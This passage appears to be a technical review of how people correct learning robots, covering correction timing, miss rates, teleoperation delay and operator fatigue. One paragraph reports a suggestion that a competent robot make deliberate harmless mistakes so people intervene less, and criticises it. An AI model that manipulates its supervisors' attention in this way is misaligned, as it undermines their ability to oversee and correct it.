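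With legible motion, people first corrected the good robot after an average of 13.6 s and the poor one after 14.8 s. With predictable motion, the averages were 13.5 s and 14.3 s. The difference was greater when measured by distance, as people stopped the good robot with about 15% of its path left and the poor one with about 4.5% left. Wang and colleagues also estimated which goals the motion suggested at each moment, and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between those and the correct goal. By this measure too, people tolerated more error from the poor robot. The researchers report these differences only for legible and predictable motion. To their surprise, they found no clear evidence that legible motion by itself led to earlier corrections.

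A gap of 0.8 to 1.2 s is at least as long as a whole reaction to a visible event, so reflexes can't easily explain it. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect a lot from a good robot and step in at the first sign that it may fall short, but give a poor robot the benefit of the doubt until it is plainly about to fail.

People could produce the same pattern by trying to save effort. Someone who expects to have to place three shapes out of four anyway might let the arm carry each one most of the way and push it only for the last few centimetres. This would not indicate tolerance, and the timing data fit it just as well. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the tests treat 1,950 corrections from 60 people as independent. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the results.

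The experiment undermines the idea that a robot's competence must make people more lenient, but it doesn't directly refute Zhu and colleagues' theory, because no participant watched a robot improve. If a learner is built to assume that the threshold for taking over rises with competence, it may have the direction wrong.

### What an uncorrected trial means

A learner that reads a correction as a sign of failure and silence as approval will sometimes be wrong in both cases. Wang and colleagues report that people missed 11.3% of the needed corrections with the poor robot and 2.8% with the good one. People made unnecessary corrections, on trials that would have succeeded, 2.0% of the time with the poor robot and 9.8% with the good one.

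The researchers had predicted the opposite of both results. They expected trust in the good robot to make people miss its failures, and distrust of the poor one to make them interfere needlessly. They attribute the actual results, too, to high expectations and the benefit of the doubt.

Participants missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second. The paper gives rates of 8% and 1% for the last 32 trials, so the first-half rates must have been about 14% and 5%. People were probably still learning to recognize a movement that was going to fail.

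To find out what silence means, combine these rates with how often each robot fails. Bayes' rule gives

P(failure | no correction) = m · f / (m · f + (1 − u) · (1 − f))

where f is the share of trials in which the robot would fail, m is the share of those failures that people miss, and u is the share of good trials that people correct unnecessarily. In 100 trials the poor robot would fail 75 times, and people would miss 8.5 of those failures. They would also leave alone 24.5 of the 25 good trials. That makes 33 uncorrected trials, of which 8.5, or 26%, are failures. For the good robot the same sum gives 1%.

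Wang and colleagues also report this quantity directly, as a false omission rate of 4.1% for the poor robot and 7.1% for the good one. They conclude that learning algorithms should be more cautious about reading silence as approval when the robot is highly competent. However, the calculation from their own miss rates suggests the opposite.

Averaging can't explain the gap. With the poor robot, each participant saw 48 failures in 64 trials. Someone who missed a fraction m of the failures left 48m failures uncorrected. Since that person had at most 64 uncorrected trials, failures made up at least 0.75m of those trials. The average m was 11.3%, so the average false omission rate must be at least 8.5% however the misses were distributed among participants, which makes the reported 4.1% impossible.

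The most likely explanation is that the two robots' labels are swapped in the paper for both missed corrections and false omissions.

| | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Missed corrections, as reported | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Silent trials that fail, calculated from those | 26% | 1% |
| Silent trials that fail, as reported | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Missed corrections, labels exchanged | 2.8% | 11.3% |
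| Silent trials that fail, calculated from those | 7.9% | 4.0% |
| Silent trials that fail, labels exchanged | 7.1% | 4.1% |

Two other sets of numbers in the paper's appendix support this. The appendix lists 1,411 corrections of the poor robot, while the reported rates imply only about 1,287 and the exchanged rates imply 1,409. For the good robot, it lists 539 corrections, while the reported rates imply 608 and the exchanged rates imply 568. The exchanged rates are closer in both cases, though not exact. The appendix also repeats the analysis without the first few trials. With the first eight removed and the labels exchanged, the calculated rates are 4.0% and 3.0%, close to the reported 4.0% and 3.1%.

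The rates of unnecessary corrections seem to be labeled correctly, because swapping them too would leave only about 455 corrections of the good robot, fewer than the appendix lists. All of this is inferred from arithmetic, and only the original recordings could confirm it.

If the inference is right, the finding on misses reverses, and people overlooked about one in nine of the good robot's failures and hardly any of the poor robot's, as Wang and colleagues had first predicted. The benefit of the doubt would then explain late corrections of the poor robot but not missing ones. People watching the good robot would be quick to act when something looked wrong but more likely to miss a failure.

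With either set of labels, silence is safer to trust when the robot is good. When people stay silent, the chance that the robot will fail is 26% for the poor robot and 1% for the good one under the original miss rates, and 8% and 4% under the exchanged rates. The paper's lesson is partly right, though, because with the exchanged labels silence is weaker evidence of success for the good robot. People were 35 times as likely to stay silent when the poor robot was going to succeed as when it was going to fail, but only 8 times as likely with the good robot. Silence about the good robot is still safer to trust because that robot was so likely to succeed in the first place.

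A learner that gives silence a constant weight will therefore be wrong at some stage of training. The total number of mislabelled trials shrinks as the robot improves. If a robot failed once in a hundred trials, then at the good robot's exchanged rates only about 0.1% of silent trials would be failures. But those failures would still be 11% of all failures, and the learner may have hardly any other examples of the situations where they happen.

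Wang and colleagues argue that missed corrections do more damage than unnecessary ones, because an unnecessary correction still shows a right way to do the task, while a missed one teaches the learner that a failure is acceptable. They would accept more unnecessary corrections to get fewer misses. They also suggest that a competent robot might occasionally make deliberate, harmless mistakes so that people interfere less. This would be risky if people overlook a good robot's mistakes as often as the exchanged figures imply, because the learner would store some of the deliberate mistakes as approved behaviour.

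### Predicting a takeover from the motion

These calculations concern trials in which the person never takes over. Some learners, including the one in *Learning from Interventions*, also treat the early part of a trial that ends in a takeover as approved.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, show that early silence is only weak evidence that a movement is sound. They used data from what appears to be an enlarged version of the same experiment, with 120 people, 7,435 movements and 3,585 first corrections. Many people waited until the very end of the movement to correct it. They analysed corrections made by the time the robot had covered 70%, 80%, 90% or 100% of its path, and left out earlier cut-offs because corrections that early made up only 6.5% of the data. Suppose that by some early point people have corrected 6% of the movements that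 are going to fail and none of the others. Silence up to then multiplies the odds that the movement is sound by 1/0.94, an increase of about 6%, which is so small that the learner might as well ignore it.

The follow-up mainly aimed to use the moment of takeover as information. The researchers trained a neural network to predict, from the robot's planned path, the probability that a person would have stepped in by each time step. Seven features described the motion, and all except steadiness (in the table below) were calculated using the correct goal. The researchers then removed one feature at a time to see whether the predictions got worse.

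| Feature | What it measures | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Path efficiency | How much the latest step has lengthened the total path to the goal | Worse with corrections up to 80%, 90% and 100% |
| Direct heading | Whether the arm is moving straight towards the goal | Worse at 80% and 90% |
| Natural heading | Whether it is moving the way a smooth path to the goal would | Worse at 80% |
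| Steadiness | Whether it is moving in the same direction as a moment ago | Worse at 100% |
| Distance to goal | How far the arm still has to go | Better at 70%, 80% and 90% |
| Natural position | How far the arm is from where a smooth path would soon put it | No effect singled out |
| Legibility | How clearly the motion so far points to the goal | No effect singled out |

For comparison, they trained a second network on path efficiency alone. This network reflects a common assumption in learning from corrections, called Boltzmann rationality, that a correction becomes exponentially more likely as the robot's behaviour gets further from the best available. Across 200 random splits of the data into training and test sets, the network with seven features was better at predicting whether and when people would step in, especially once the data included late corrections.

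A likely reason is that people watching an arm notice it heading in the wrong direction long before the detour adds much distance. If an arm starts 40 cm from the board and heads for a hole 5 cm to one side of the correct one, then halfway there the detour has lengthened its path to the correct hole by less than 1%, but its heading is 14° off. With 5 cm to go, the path is about 5% too long and the heading is 48° off.

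Wang and colleagues also conclude that people respond to the history of the movement as well as its present state. The comparison doesn't establish that, because the researchers removed features but gave both networks the history. It does show that people object to more than inefficient paths. A broader definition of optimality that counted heading for the wrong colour as a serious fault from the start might have done better.

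To infer the goal, the researchers ran the prediction backwards. If g is a possible goal, ξ the robot's planned path and t the moment of takeover, then

P(g | t, ξ) ∝ P(t | g, ξ)

provided that all goals are equally likely beforehand. In other words, the learner goes through candidate positions on the board, 1 cm apart, and asks of each how likely a person would be to step in at this moment if that were where the shape belonged. A takeover while the arm is heading smoothly for the red hole makes the red hole an unlikely goal.

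They combined the timing with where the person first gripped the robot and the direction in which the person began to move it, using a weighted product with an exponent of 0.8 on timing and 0.2 on position and direction. For corrections made in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the path, the combination located the goal better than timing alone or position and direction alone. A robot could use this to start helping before the person has finished the correction. When the data also included corrections made later in the path, adding the timing made the estimate worse than using position and direction alone. By then the person was often gripping the arm close to the goal, so the position already showed where the goal was.

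Timing didn't help at the end of a correction either. People usually let go of the gripper very near the correct hole, which left almost nothing to infer. Wang and colleagues think timing might still help in tasks where the end position is weaker evidence of what the person wanted.

Reaction delay does little harm to this method because the network learns from the times when people actually took hold of the arm, so its predictions already include their average delay. To allow for variation in that delay, the researchers average the predicted probability over a 1.2 s window around each takeover. This still leaves a useful signal in a movement that lasts about 14 s, but it would not work for a robot that makes its mistakes within a second.

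### Stalled progress

Testing whether people respond to history requires a measure of how well the robot is doing at every step. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) had such a measure because the study was run in simulation. Eight people with experience of teleoperation (controlling a robot from a distance) supervised a robot while it learned three simulated manipulation tasks. They watched two camera views and took over with a SpaceMouse, a knob that steers the gripper. The study recorded about 200,000 steps, about 40,000 of them under human control.

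The researchers then trained a separate reference policy on each task and used its value function, V*, to score every situation. V* is close to γ^d, where d is the number of steps the reference policy would still need to finish the task and γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a situation 100 steps from success scores 0.37 and one 50 steps away scores 0.61, so V* rises as the robot makes progress.

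When people took over, the robot's current action was about as good, relative to the best one available, as at other times. But unlike at other times, V* had levelled off or fallen over the preceding steps. Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that people take over because progress has stalled, and that models that trigger a takeover as soon as the robot chooses a bad action are wrong.

Reaction delay could produce part of this result. Suppose the robot makes one bad move, a person decides at once to step in, and their hand arrives 0.6 s later. By then the robot's current action may be sensible, while the damage from the bad one appears as a recent drop in V*. A fairer test would also compare the actions from about half a second before the takeover. The procedure may also have contributed. Participants learned an intervention protocol beforehand, and the paper describes them as stepping in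 when they judged the robot to be unsuccessful or making too little progress. If the protocol told them to do that, the study partly measured how well they followed it.

The same scores also measure the quality of the corrections. For each action, the researchers divided the number of steps that would remain until success by the number that would remain after the best action. The best action therefore scores 1, while demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrective actions 3.16. If the best action would leave 20 steps, those averages correspond to about 38 and 63 steps. About 83% of the takeovers made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30% moved the robot further from success.

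Corrections still helped on the whole. Depending on the participant, the person's action scored higher than the robot's own in 52% to 70% of cases. In the other 30% to 48%, the robot's action scored at least as high. This is hard to reconcile with how *π∗0.6* labels every human correction as better than expected.

Some of those low scores may reflect a difference in method more than a lack of skill. After training, the learner's final policy usually favored different actions from the ones people had chosen in the same situations, although people and policy both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. The researchers suggest that there was more than one good solution, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A person planning to grasp from the right may interrupt a grasp from the left that would have worked, and will then score lower against the reference policy for taking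 a longer route. So a takeover can mean that the robot was failing, or only that it was doing the task differently. Teegavarapu and colleagues' learning algorithm therefore treats corrections as hints about what to try, not as actions it must copy.

They also built a simulated supervisor from their findings. At each step it takes over with a probability that depends on recent progress:

P(takeover) = α if V*(now) − V*(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

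Here k is how far back the supervisor looks, δ is the least progress they will accept, and α and β are takeover rates estimated from the human data. This is close to the threshold on accumulated error that Zhu and colleagues use. The main difference is that progress in one part of the window can offset a setback in another, whereas accumulated errors never cancel.

The researchers tried window lengths from 1 to 32 steps and a range of values for δ, and kept the combination that best matched the human takeovers. They then tested it on held-out recordings. The model caught 61% of the moments when people intervened, but only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real interventions. A model based on bad single actions caught 45%, with 11% of its flags correct, and random guessing scored 8% on both measures. Progress therefore predicts interventions better than bad single actions do, but still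 poorly. These rates imply that the model flagged about 29% of all moments, while people intervened in about 8%. The paper describes the tuning data as held out too, but does not specify whether the tuning and the test used the same recordings.

Four people supervised six learning algorithms on two of the simulated tasks, and the researchers ranked the algorithms by final success rate. The more impressive result is that the algorithms ranked in exactly the same order when the progress-based supervisor replaced the people. Neither of the other simulated supervisors reproduced that order, and a random ordering would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching it. But two of the six algorithms were versions of the researchers' own method, and a matching order doesn't show whether the simulated supervisor intervenes at the right moments.

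The progress model also depends on V*, which the researchers could calculate only because they already had a policy that could do each task. No such policy exists for a real robot learning something new. Researchers can use the model in place of a supervisor to compare algorithms in simulation, but they can't use it to learn why a particular person took over a particular robot.

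## Delay in the control link and in the operator's picture

Reaction delay mostly shifts the time at which a correction starts, but system latency also changes the motion that the learner will copy. Suppose an operator with slow reflexes and an operator with a slow video link take over at the same moment. The first sees the robot where it is and can steer it straight back. The second sees the robot where it was half a second ago and steers by that picture, so the log contains overshoots and pauses that the same person wouldn't have produced standing next to the robot.

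A person's own delay overlaps somewhat with delay in the equipment, because it is present the whole time they steer. But people have lived with their own delay since childhood and plan their movements around it. Equipment delay adds to it and differs from one robot to the next.

### Move and wait

In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) had people grasp a small block with a remote-controlled gripper whose response was delayed by up to about 3 s. The researchers found that they could predict how long the task would take with a delay from measurements unrelated to the delay.

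Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, describes the behaviour that makes this possible. Most operators, without any instruction to do so, made a movement, stopped until they could see its result, and then made the next one. He called this "move-and-wait". Each wait costs one round trip plus the time to react to the fresh picture, so in outline

T = T₀ + N · (d + r)

where T₀ is the time the task takes without delay, N is the number of waits, d is the round-trip delay and r is the reaction time. A task that takes 8 s without delay and needs ten waits would take 40 s with a delay of 3 s and a reaction time of 0.2 s.

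Ferrell's manipulator could only move in two directions and grasp. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the experiment with an arm that copied the operator's arm and hand movements in six directions. He delayed the picture by 3.5 s by running videotape from one machine that recorded it to another that played it back. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and lowered a plate with a hole in it over a peg. The tasks took about ten times as long as with a live picture, and the time again rose in proportion to the number of waits.

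The delay slowed precise work most. In the plate task, final positioning took about as long with a tight hole as with a loose one when the picture was live, but the tight hole took clearly longer with the delay. People had also learned to judge depth on the flat screen by wobbling an object around its final position, which worked well with a live picture but was impossible with a 3.5 s delay.

Move-and-wait completes the task, but it makes poor training data. During each wait, the log shows a command to stay still partway through the task, and nothing in the robot's camera picture explains why. The operator's hand also drifts during the wait, and a learner would record that drift as a series of commands. Black's operators could not hold the control steady for 3.5 s, although they were allowed to use both hands. Breathing alone moved it enough to matter in fine alignment, and tiredness made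 the drift worse.

People start to wait at much shorter delays than these. In *A Rate-Controlled Teleoperator Task With Simulated Transport Delays*, Pennington (1983) had four people insert a probe into a row of holes with a simulated arm, at delays of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 s. At delays of 0.25 s or more, they switched from continuous control to a move-and-wait strategy. Completion time rose linearly with the delay, but alignment accuracy did not change. Pennington had told them that accuracy mattered more than speed, so they may have stayed accurate by taking longer.

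Stopping to wait for the picture also works only if the task doesn't change in the meantime. An operator following a moving object can't do this, because the object will have moved on by the time the picture arrives.

### Why an old picture causes overshoot

An operator who doesn't stop to wait will tend to overshoot. Suppose the operator sees the robot's error and steers against it in proportion to its size:

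dx/dt = −k · x(t − τ)

Here x is the error, τ is the total delay between an error and the robot's response to it (including the operator's own delay), and k is how hard the operator corrects. With k at 2 per second, an operator who sees a 6 cm error on the screen moves the robot back at 12 cm/s.

A trial solution for the error, x = e^(st), gives s = −k · e^(−sτ). This equation has real solutions only if kτ is at most 1/e, about 0.37, and in that range the error dies away without crossing zero. Above 1/e, s becomes complex and the error swings from side to side. At kτ = π/2, about 1.57, the swings stop shrinking, and beyond that they grow.

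| kτ | k when τ is 0.5 s | What the error does |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/e | Up to 0.74 per second | Shrinks without overshoot |
| 1/e to π/2 | 0.74 to 3.1 per second | Overshoots, in shrinking swings |
| Above π/2 | Above 3.1 per second | Swings ever more widely |

The gripper from the earlier examples is 6 cm off its line when the operator starts to steer, with k at 2 per second and τ at 0.5 s. For the first half second, the operator responds to the full 6 cm and drives the gripper back at 12 cm/s. It is then exactly on the line, but the operator is still responding to its position half a second earlier, when it had only just started to move. The gripper therefore overshoots and is 3 cm off on the other side at 1 s. It swings back across the line to 1.4 cm off at about 2.2 s, and takes about 3.6 s in total to settle within 0.5 cm. If the operator corrected at only 0.7 per second, the gripper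 would settle within 0.5 cm in about 2.1 s and never overshoot.

The best response to delay is to correct more gently. If the delay doubles, the largest safe correction strength, k, halves. *Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* expresses the same limit as bandwidth, meaning the fastest changes a person can follow through the control loop, and reports that a tracking test with a human operator supported the analysis.

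Unlike the equation, real operators vary how hard they correct, anticipate where the robot will be, and stop altogether when they lose track, as in move-and-wait. The equation fits best before someone has adapted to the delay. This may be common in takeovers, where the person controls the robot for a few seconds at a time and often starts with an urgent correction.

### Where the delay comes from

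The Maniformer team, which collects robot training data on a large scale for the Chinese company AgiBot, breaks the total down in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026):

T_total = T_ctrl + T_proc + max T_i + T_video

T_ctrl is the time to transmit the command, T_proc the time to process it, T_i the time body part i takes to respond, and T_video the time for the picture to come back. The maximum is over the parts the task needs, assuming they all start to move together. Suppose the delays are 20 ms for the command, 50 ms for processing, 80 ms for the arm, 150 ms for the gripper and 100 ms for the video. The total is 320 ms, and a faster arm would not lower it because the gripper is slower. In the team's experience, the usual bottlenecks are the gripper or hand, the waist and the wheeled base.

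Processing delay is easy to underestimate. Systems smooth the operator's movements with filters, and the team observed some that took less than 0.01 ms to compute but made the motion lag by more than 200 ms at certain frequencies. The lag arises because filters use past input. One that averages the last 0.4 s of hand positions gives a result that is on average 0.2 s old, however fast the computer. The team therefore recommends measuring the time between the operator's input and the robot's actual movement.

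The network may account for only a small part of the total delay. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026), three operators steered a guidewire, the thin wire that surgeons thread through blood vessels, over a real remote connection. The median one-way delay was 8.6 ms for commands and 16.8 ms for video, and the operators reached the target in all nine attempts. On such a link, one badly chosen filter could add several times more delay than the network. The researchers also emulated much worse connections, with median delays of up to 392 ms for commands and 523 ms for video.

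The Maniformer team measured the effect of latency by having operators move a simulated gripper to random positions and orientations as fast as they could. The targets were 2, 4 or 8 cm in size, with ten trials per condition. The team added delay to the system's own latency of about 33 ms. For the 2 cm target, the average time was about 13 s with no added delay, 26 s with 200 ms added and 62 s with 800 ms added.

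Move-and-wait alone can hardly explain such a steep rise. With a delay of 800 ms and another 0.2 s to react, each wait would last 1 s, so operators would have to wait 49 times to add 49 s to a task that took 13 s without the delay. The team describes operators who overshot, waited for the picture and then reversed, which is closer to the middle row of the table above.

The team advises keeping latency below about 100 ms, because people hardly perceive a smaller lag and further cuts save little time. The three averages for the small target don't by themselves show that the saving is so small. The first 200 ms of delay added 13 s, and each further 200 ms added about 12 s. If the first 100 ms added almost no time, the second 100 ms would have had to add nearly all of the 13 s. Cutting latency below 100 ms may therefore be worthwhile for fine work, but ten trials per condition from a small group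 of operators are too few to be sure.

Slow connections usually have other faults too, and their effects are hard to tell apart unless an experiment varies each fault separately. *TeleSim* (2025) ran 300 trials of a fine manipulation task at three levels of network quality. Success fell from 92% at the best level to 28% at the worst, and completion time more than tripled, but the picture also became much poorer, so the decline can't be attributed to delay alone. *TEAR* (2026) varied latency and packet loss separately in a simulated task. Higher latency mainly made the successful trials longer. Packet loss had little effect at moderate rates but reduced the number of successes at severe rates.

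Keeping only successful demonstrations would therefore filter out much of the harm from lost packets but little of the harm from delay, because the delayed demonstrations succeed and enter the training set with their hesitations.

### What a policy keeps from clumsy demonstrations

The Maniformer team also trained four policies to move one block with a two-armed robot's right arm and then another with its left. Each policy learned from 100 demonstrations, of which 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% contained pauses and detours. On average, the wrists travelled 33% further in the demonstrations with pauses and detours than in the clean ones, and the jerk, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes, was about 1.8 times as high.

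| | Demonstrations, 0% to 80% clumsy | Policy, 0% to 80% clumsy | Share of the increase that the policy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist path | 0.83 to 1.04 m | 0.94 to 1.13 m | About 90% |
| Joint jerk | 3.29 to 5.46 rad/s³ | 3.23 to 4.21 rad/s³ | About 45% |

The policies smoothed out more than half of the extra roughness in the demonstrations but kept nearly all of the extra distance. The time to finish rose from 25.3 to 32.6 s, and almost half of that increase had already appeared when 20% of the demonstrations were clumsy. The robot reversed direction 10 times per metre travelled, up from 3.2. Smoothing the recorded motion would not have solved this, because the path would still have been too long.

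However, the team in this experiment added the detours on purpose, and nobody was struggling with a delay, so the 90% figure may not hold for detours that a delay causes. A policy might partly average out overshoots, because they go left on some occasions and right on others, but it can't average out a detour that always bulges the same way. Waits are also harder to learn from than detours. The operator stops because the picture hasn't caught up, but the robot's cameras record the same scene whether the operator is waiting or about to move. The policy may therefore learn to hesitate at random in places where operators often waited.

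Black found that delay-induced errors cluster around the precise parts of a task, where a wrong movement is most likely to make the robot fail. The experiment involved only one task and one type of policy, but it showed that the policies copied wasted motion from demonstrations even though those demonstrations had completed the task.

### When some delay helps

A more direct test is to vary the delay while people record demonstrations and then train a policy on each set. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *OpenHLM* with a humanoid robot that copies the movements of an operator in a motion-tracking suit. The software that keeps the robot balanced works better if it receives the next movement in advance. Because the operator is moving live, giving the software 0.2 s of future movement requires keeping the robot 0.2 s behind the operator. The researchers call this delay the preview latency.

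They tried delays of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 s. For each delay, they collected 40 demonstrations of the robot walking to a table and placing a cola can on a mat, then trained a separate policy. Each policy had five attempts, worth three points each. The policy trained with a 0.2 s delay scored 10 out of 15 points (67%), and the one with 0.6 s scored 2 (13%). The difference is large enough to take seriously, although a repeat could easily move either score by several points.

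Demonstrations took about 35 s on average with no preview or 0.2 s of preview, and 41 s with 0.6 s. The time rose by only 17% while the score fell by four fifths, so a team that monitored only how long its operators took would have underestimated the problem. Part of the fall may have arisen when the policy ran, because the preview setting also changes how the balancing software handles the policy's commands. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect on the demonstrations.

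The robot responded fastest with zero preview, and operators liked this setting best for working with the hands while standing still. But with this setting the robot stuttered and stamped when it walked, whether a person or the policy controlled it. Hu and colleagues chose a preview of 0.2 s for all their later work.

This delay is already twice the Maniformer team's limit of 100 ms, before counting the video and the robot's own response. The two recommendations are compatible because they concern different robots. An arm bolted to a table gains nothing from a late command, while a walking robot uses the wait to plan its balance. Builders should remove delay that has no benefit, such as that from a slow video encoder. Delay from a filter or a preview adds smoothness, and the right amount depends on how much smoothness the robot needs. Hu and colleagues expect the best delay setting to fall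 as balancing software relies less on previewing what comes next.

### Acting ahead of the delay

If the delay can't be removed, a computer can try to predict what is happening at the robot's end. The oldest method is the predictive display, which shows the operator a model of the robot that responds to commands at once, while the real robot receives them late. Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn (1966), in *Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay*, tested one with 30 people who drove a vehicle that responded to their commands 2.6 s late. At their highest speed of 5 miles per hour, the vehicle travelled 5.8 m during the delay.

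Such a display shows where the robot will be if nothing unexpected happens, and it can't show that an object has slipped unless someone has modelled the slip. Simulated touch has the same problem. In a Delft thesis, Van Opstal (2026) let operators feel forces calculated in a simulation so that they didn't have to wait for the real ones. When a sensor on the robot detected contact with an object missing from the simulation, the system added the object, but the operator could feel it only after information about it had crossed the link.

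Learning can also suffer, because the operator acts on the model's picture while the log normally stores the robot's camera picture. If the two differ, the operator's commands respond to something the learner never sees.

Penco, Mouret and Ivaldi (2021), in *Prescient whole-body teleoperation of humanoid robots*, predict the operator instead. Their robot guesses what the operator is about to do and does it early, so that the delayed video appears to be in step with the operator's own movements. It works as follows:

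1. The operator first performs each task a few times without delay. From these examples the system learns a probability distribution over the paths of the hands, waist and joints.
2. In use, the robot follows the delayed commands for about a second, until it recognises which task they belong to.
3. It then adjusts the predicted path to fit the commands received so far, and keeps adjusting it as more arrive.
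4. It measures the delay in each direction and executes the part of the path that lies that far ahead.

With a round-trip delay of about 1.5 s, prediction kept the robot's hands within 1 to 1.4 cm of where the operator's undelayed commands would have put them. Without prediction they were 3 to 4 cm away, which is enough to miss an object. Even with prediction, the error grew to about 4 cm when the target was somewhere new. With a delay of about 2 s, the robot tended to follow the average of its examples, and in one case it bent its knees to pick up a box while the operator was bending only the back. One highly experienced person did all the experiments.

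The method is least suited to corrections. Penco and colleagues note that it can't anticipate a last-second change if the movement up to then has looked the same as always, and many corrections are changes of this kind. The operator sees something go wrong and breaks off, but the robot continues the abandoned movement for the length of the delay. The log is also ambiguous, because the predictor partly determined the motion that the robot executed. A learner trained on that motion would learn from the predictor's output as well as the person's commands.

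Robots can also use prediction after training. In *FABG* (2025), Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a robotic head to return people's facial expressions. At each step the policy predicts a sequence of actions, and the robot skips the first few and executes a later one, chosen to cancel the measured delays. These include the human demonstrator's reaction time, which the policy would otherwise imitate. In a test where the robot copied a person opening their mouth, it began to respond after 0.116 s, compared with 0.38 s when it averaged successive predictions and 0.83 s when it completed each predicted sequence before making a new one.

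Skipping accounts for only part of that gain, because some of it comes from making a new prediction at every step. Skipping also assumes that the policy can predict from the present picture what it should be doing a few steps later. That is reasonable for a smile that has already begun, but it would be riskier for a gripper about to touch something, since what it should do next depends on the contact.

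### Matching each command to a picture

A training example pairs an observation with an action, and delay makes it unclear which observation to use. If the video reaches the operator 0.2 s late and the operator needs 0.3 s to respond, a command logged at 1.0 s is a response to a picture the camera took at 0.5 s. A gripper moving at 10 cm/s travels 5 cm in that time.

| Frame to pair with the command at 1.0 s | What it corrects for | What can go wrong |
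|---|---|---|
| Taken at 1.0 s | Nothing | It shows events that the operator had not yet seen |
| Taken at 0.8 s, on the operator's screen at that moment | Video delay | The operator had not yet had time to respond to it |
| Taken at 0.5 s, which prompted the response | Video delay and reaction delay | The operator may have allowed for the delay and aimed ahead |

The third choice seems the most faithful, and it suits a sudden correction that nobody could have planned. During smooth steering it can shift the data too far, because a practised operator who knows about the delay gives the command that will be right when it arrives. The frame from 1.0 s may then be a better match than the one from 0.5 s. A single takeover can include both sudden corrections and smooth steering.

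A constant timing mismatch between state and action is a bias, so more data won't remove it. According to the Maniformer team, a model treats a mismatch of a few frames as if it were a real feature of the task. At 30 frames per second, a mismatch of 0.2 s is six frames.

The offset also has to be the same in every source of data. Hu and colleagues combined recordings made on the robot with cheaper ones made by a person wearing trackers and doing the task with handheld grippers. On the robot, each command came 0.2 s before the movement it produced, because of the preview. The handheld recordings involved no robot and so had no gap. The researchers shifted the actions in those recordings by 0.2 s so that the policy would learn a single relationship between observations and commands. This assumes that the robot follows its commands perfectly after 0.2 s, which they acknowledge is an approximation.

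Shifting timestamps corrects which commands are matched to which frames, but it doesn't change the recorded motion. In the example with k at 2 per second, the gripper went 3 cm past the line, and that overshoot stays in the data however the commands and frames are matched. To keep it out of the policy, a team has to shorten the delay before recording, slow the operator down, or find the overshoot afterwards and cut it out.

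## How attention and fatigue change corrections over a session

Over an hour of supervision, people tend to miss more errors, respond more slowly and shift their idea of what counts as an error, even though the delay in a video link stays much the same. These changes have several causes, which need different remedies.

| Process | What happens | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | The operator detects fewer rare events the longer they keep watching for them | A break or an interruption |
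| Mental fatigue | Thinking gets harder after sustained effort, on this task or another | Longer rest or sleep |
| Physical fatigue | Hands, arms or eyes tire, so movements become slower or less steady | Rest for that part of the body |
| Over-reliance | The operator checks the machine less because it has seldom failed | Seeing it fail |
| Practice | The operator learns what errors look like and how to fix them | Usually nothing within a session |

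Practice improves corrections over a session, while fatigue and waning attention make them worse, so performance can look steady when these effects cancel out. Sometimes practice has the larger effect. For example, the people who supervised Wang and colleagues' shape-sorting arm missed more of the needed corrections early in the session than late.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more and more submarines as their watch went on, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test Mackworth devised. A 6-inch pointer moved around a blank white face, one step per second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and the participant had to report each skip.

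Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, reports that detection dropped by about 10% after the first 30 minutes, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. People who took the break recovered fully.

Mackworth had another group wait for a telephone message while they watched. After an hour, a call urged them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. The interruption of the ringing telephone may have helped more than the encouragement did, because in another condition, telling participants to be on high alert when a second display showed an aircraft entering a danger zone made no difference.

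In later experiments, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals and concluded that attention accounts for only a small loss. The loss was larger when people had to follow something that moved, and Teichner assumed, without testing it, that tired eyes were the cause. This explanation matters for robots because a supervisor follows a moving arm or vehicle all session.

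A robot early in training makes mistakes far more often than the clock hand skipped in Mackworth's vigilance experiment. This should help its operator, since people detect frequent signals more accurately than rare ones. As the robot improves, its errors become rarer and the operator's job becomes a vigilance task. The operator's ability to detect errors should therefore decline most during sessions late in training, when each remaining error is most valuable to the learner.

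### Missing an error and choosing not to correct it

An operator who corrects fewer errors after an hour may no longer notice them, or may notice them but want more evidence before acting. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains that the detection rate can't distinguish between these two causes. Researchers can distinguish between them using signal detection theory if they also count unnecessary corrections.

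The theory supposes that every short stretch of robot behaviour gives the operator some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Sound stretches vary, so their evidence forms a bell curve. Bad stretches form another bell curve further up the scale, and the two overlap. The operator corrects whenever the evidence exceeds a certain level, called the criterion. Correcting a bad stretch is a hit, and correcting a sound one is a false alarm. Then

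d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the share of bad stretches that the operator corrects and F is the share of sound ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves. The criterion, c, is measured from the point midway between them, and a higher value means a more cautious operator.

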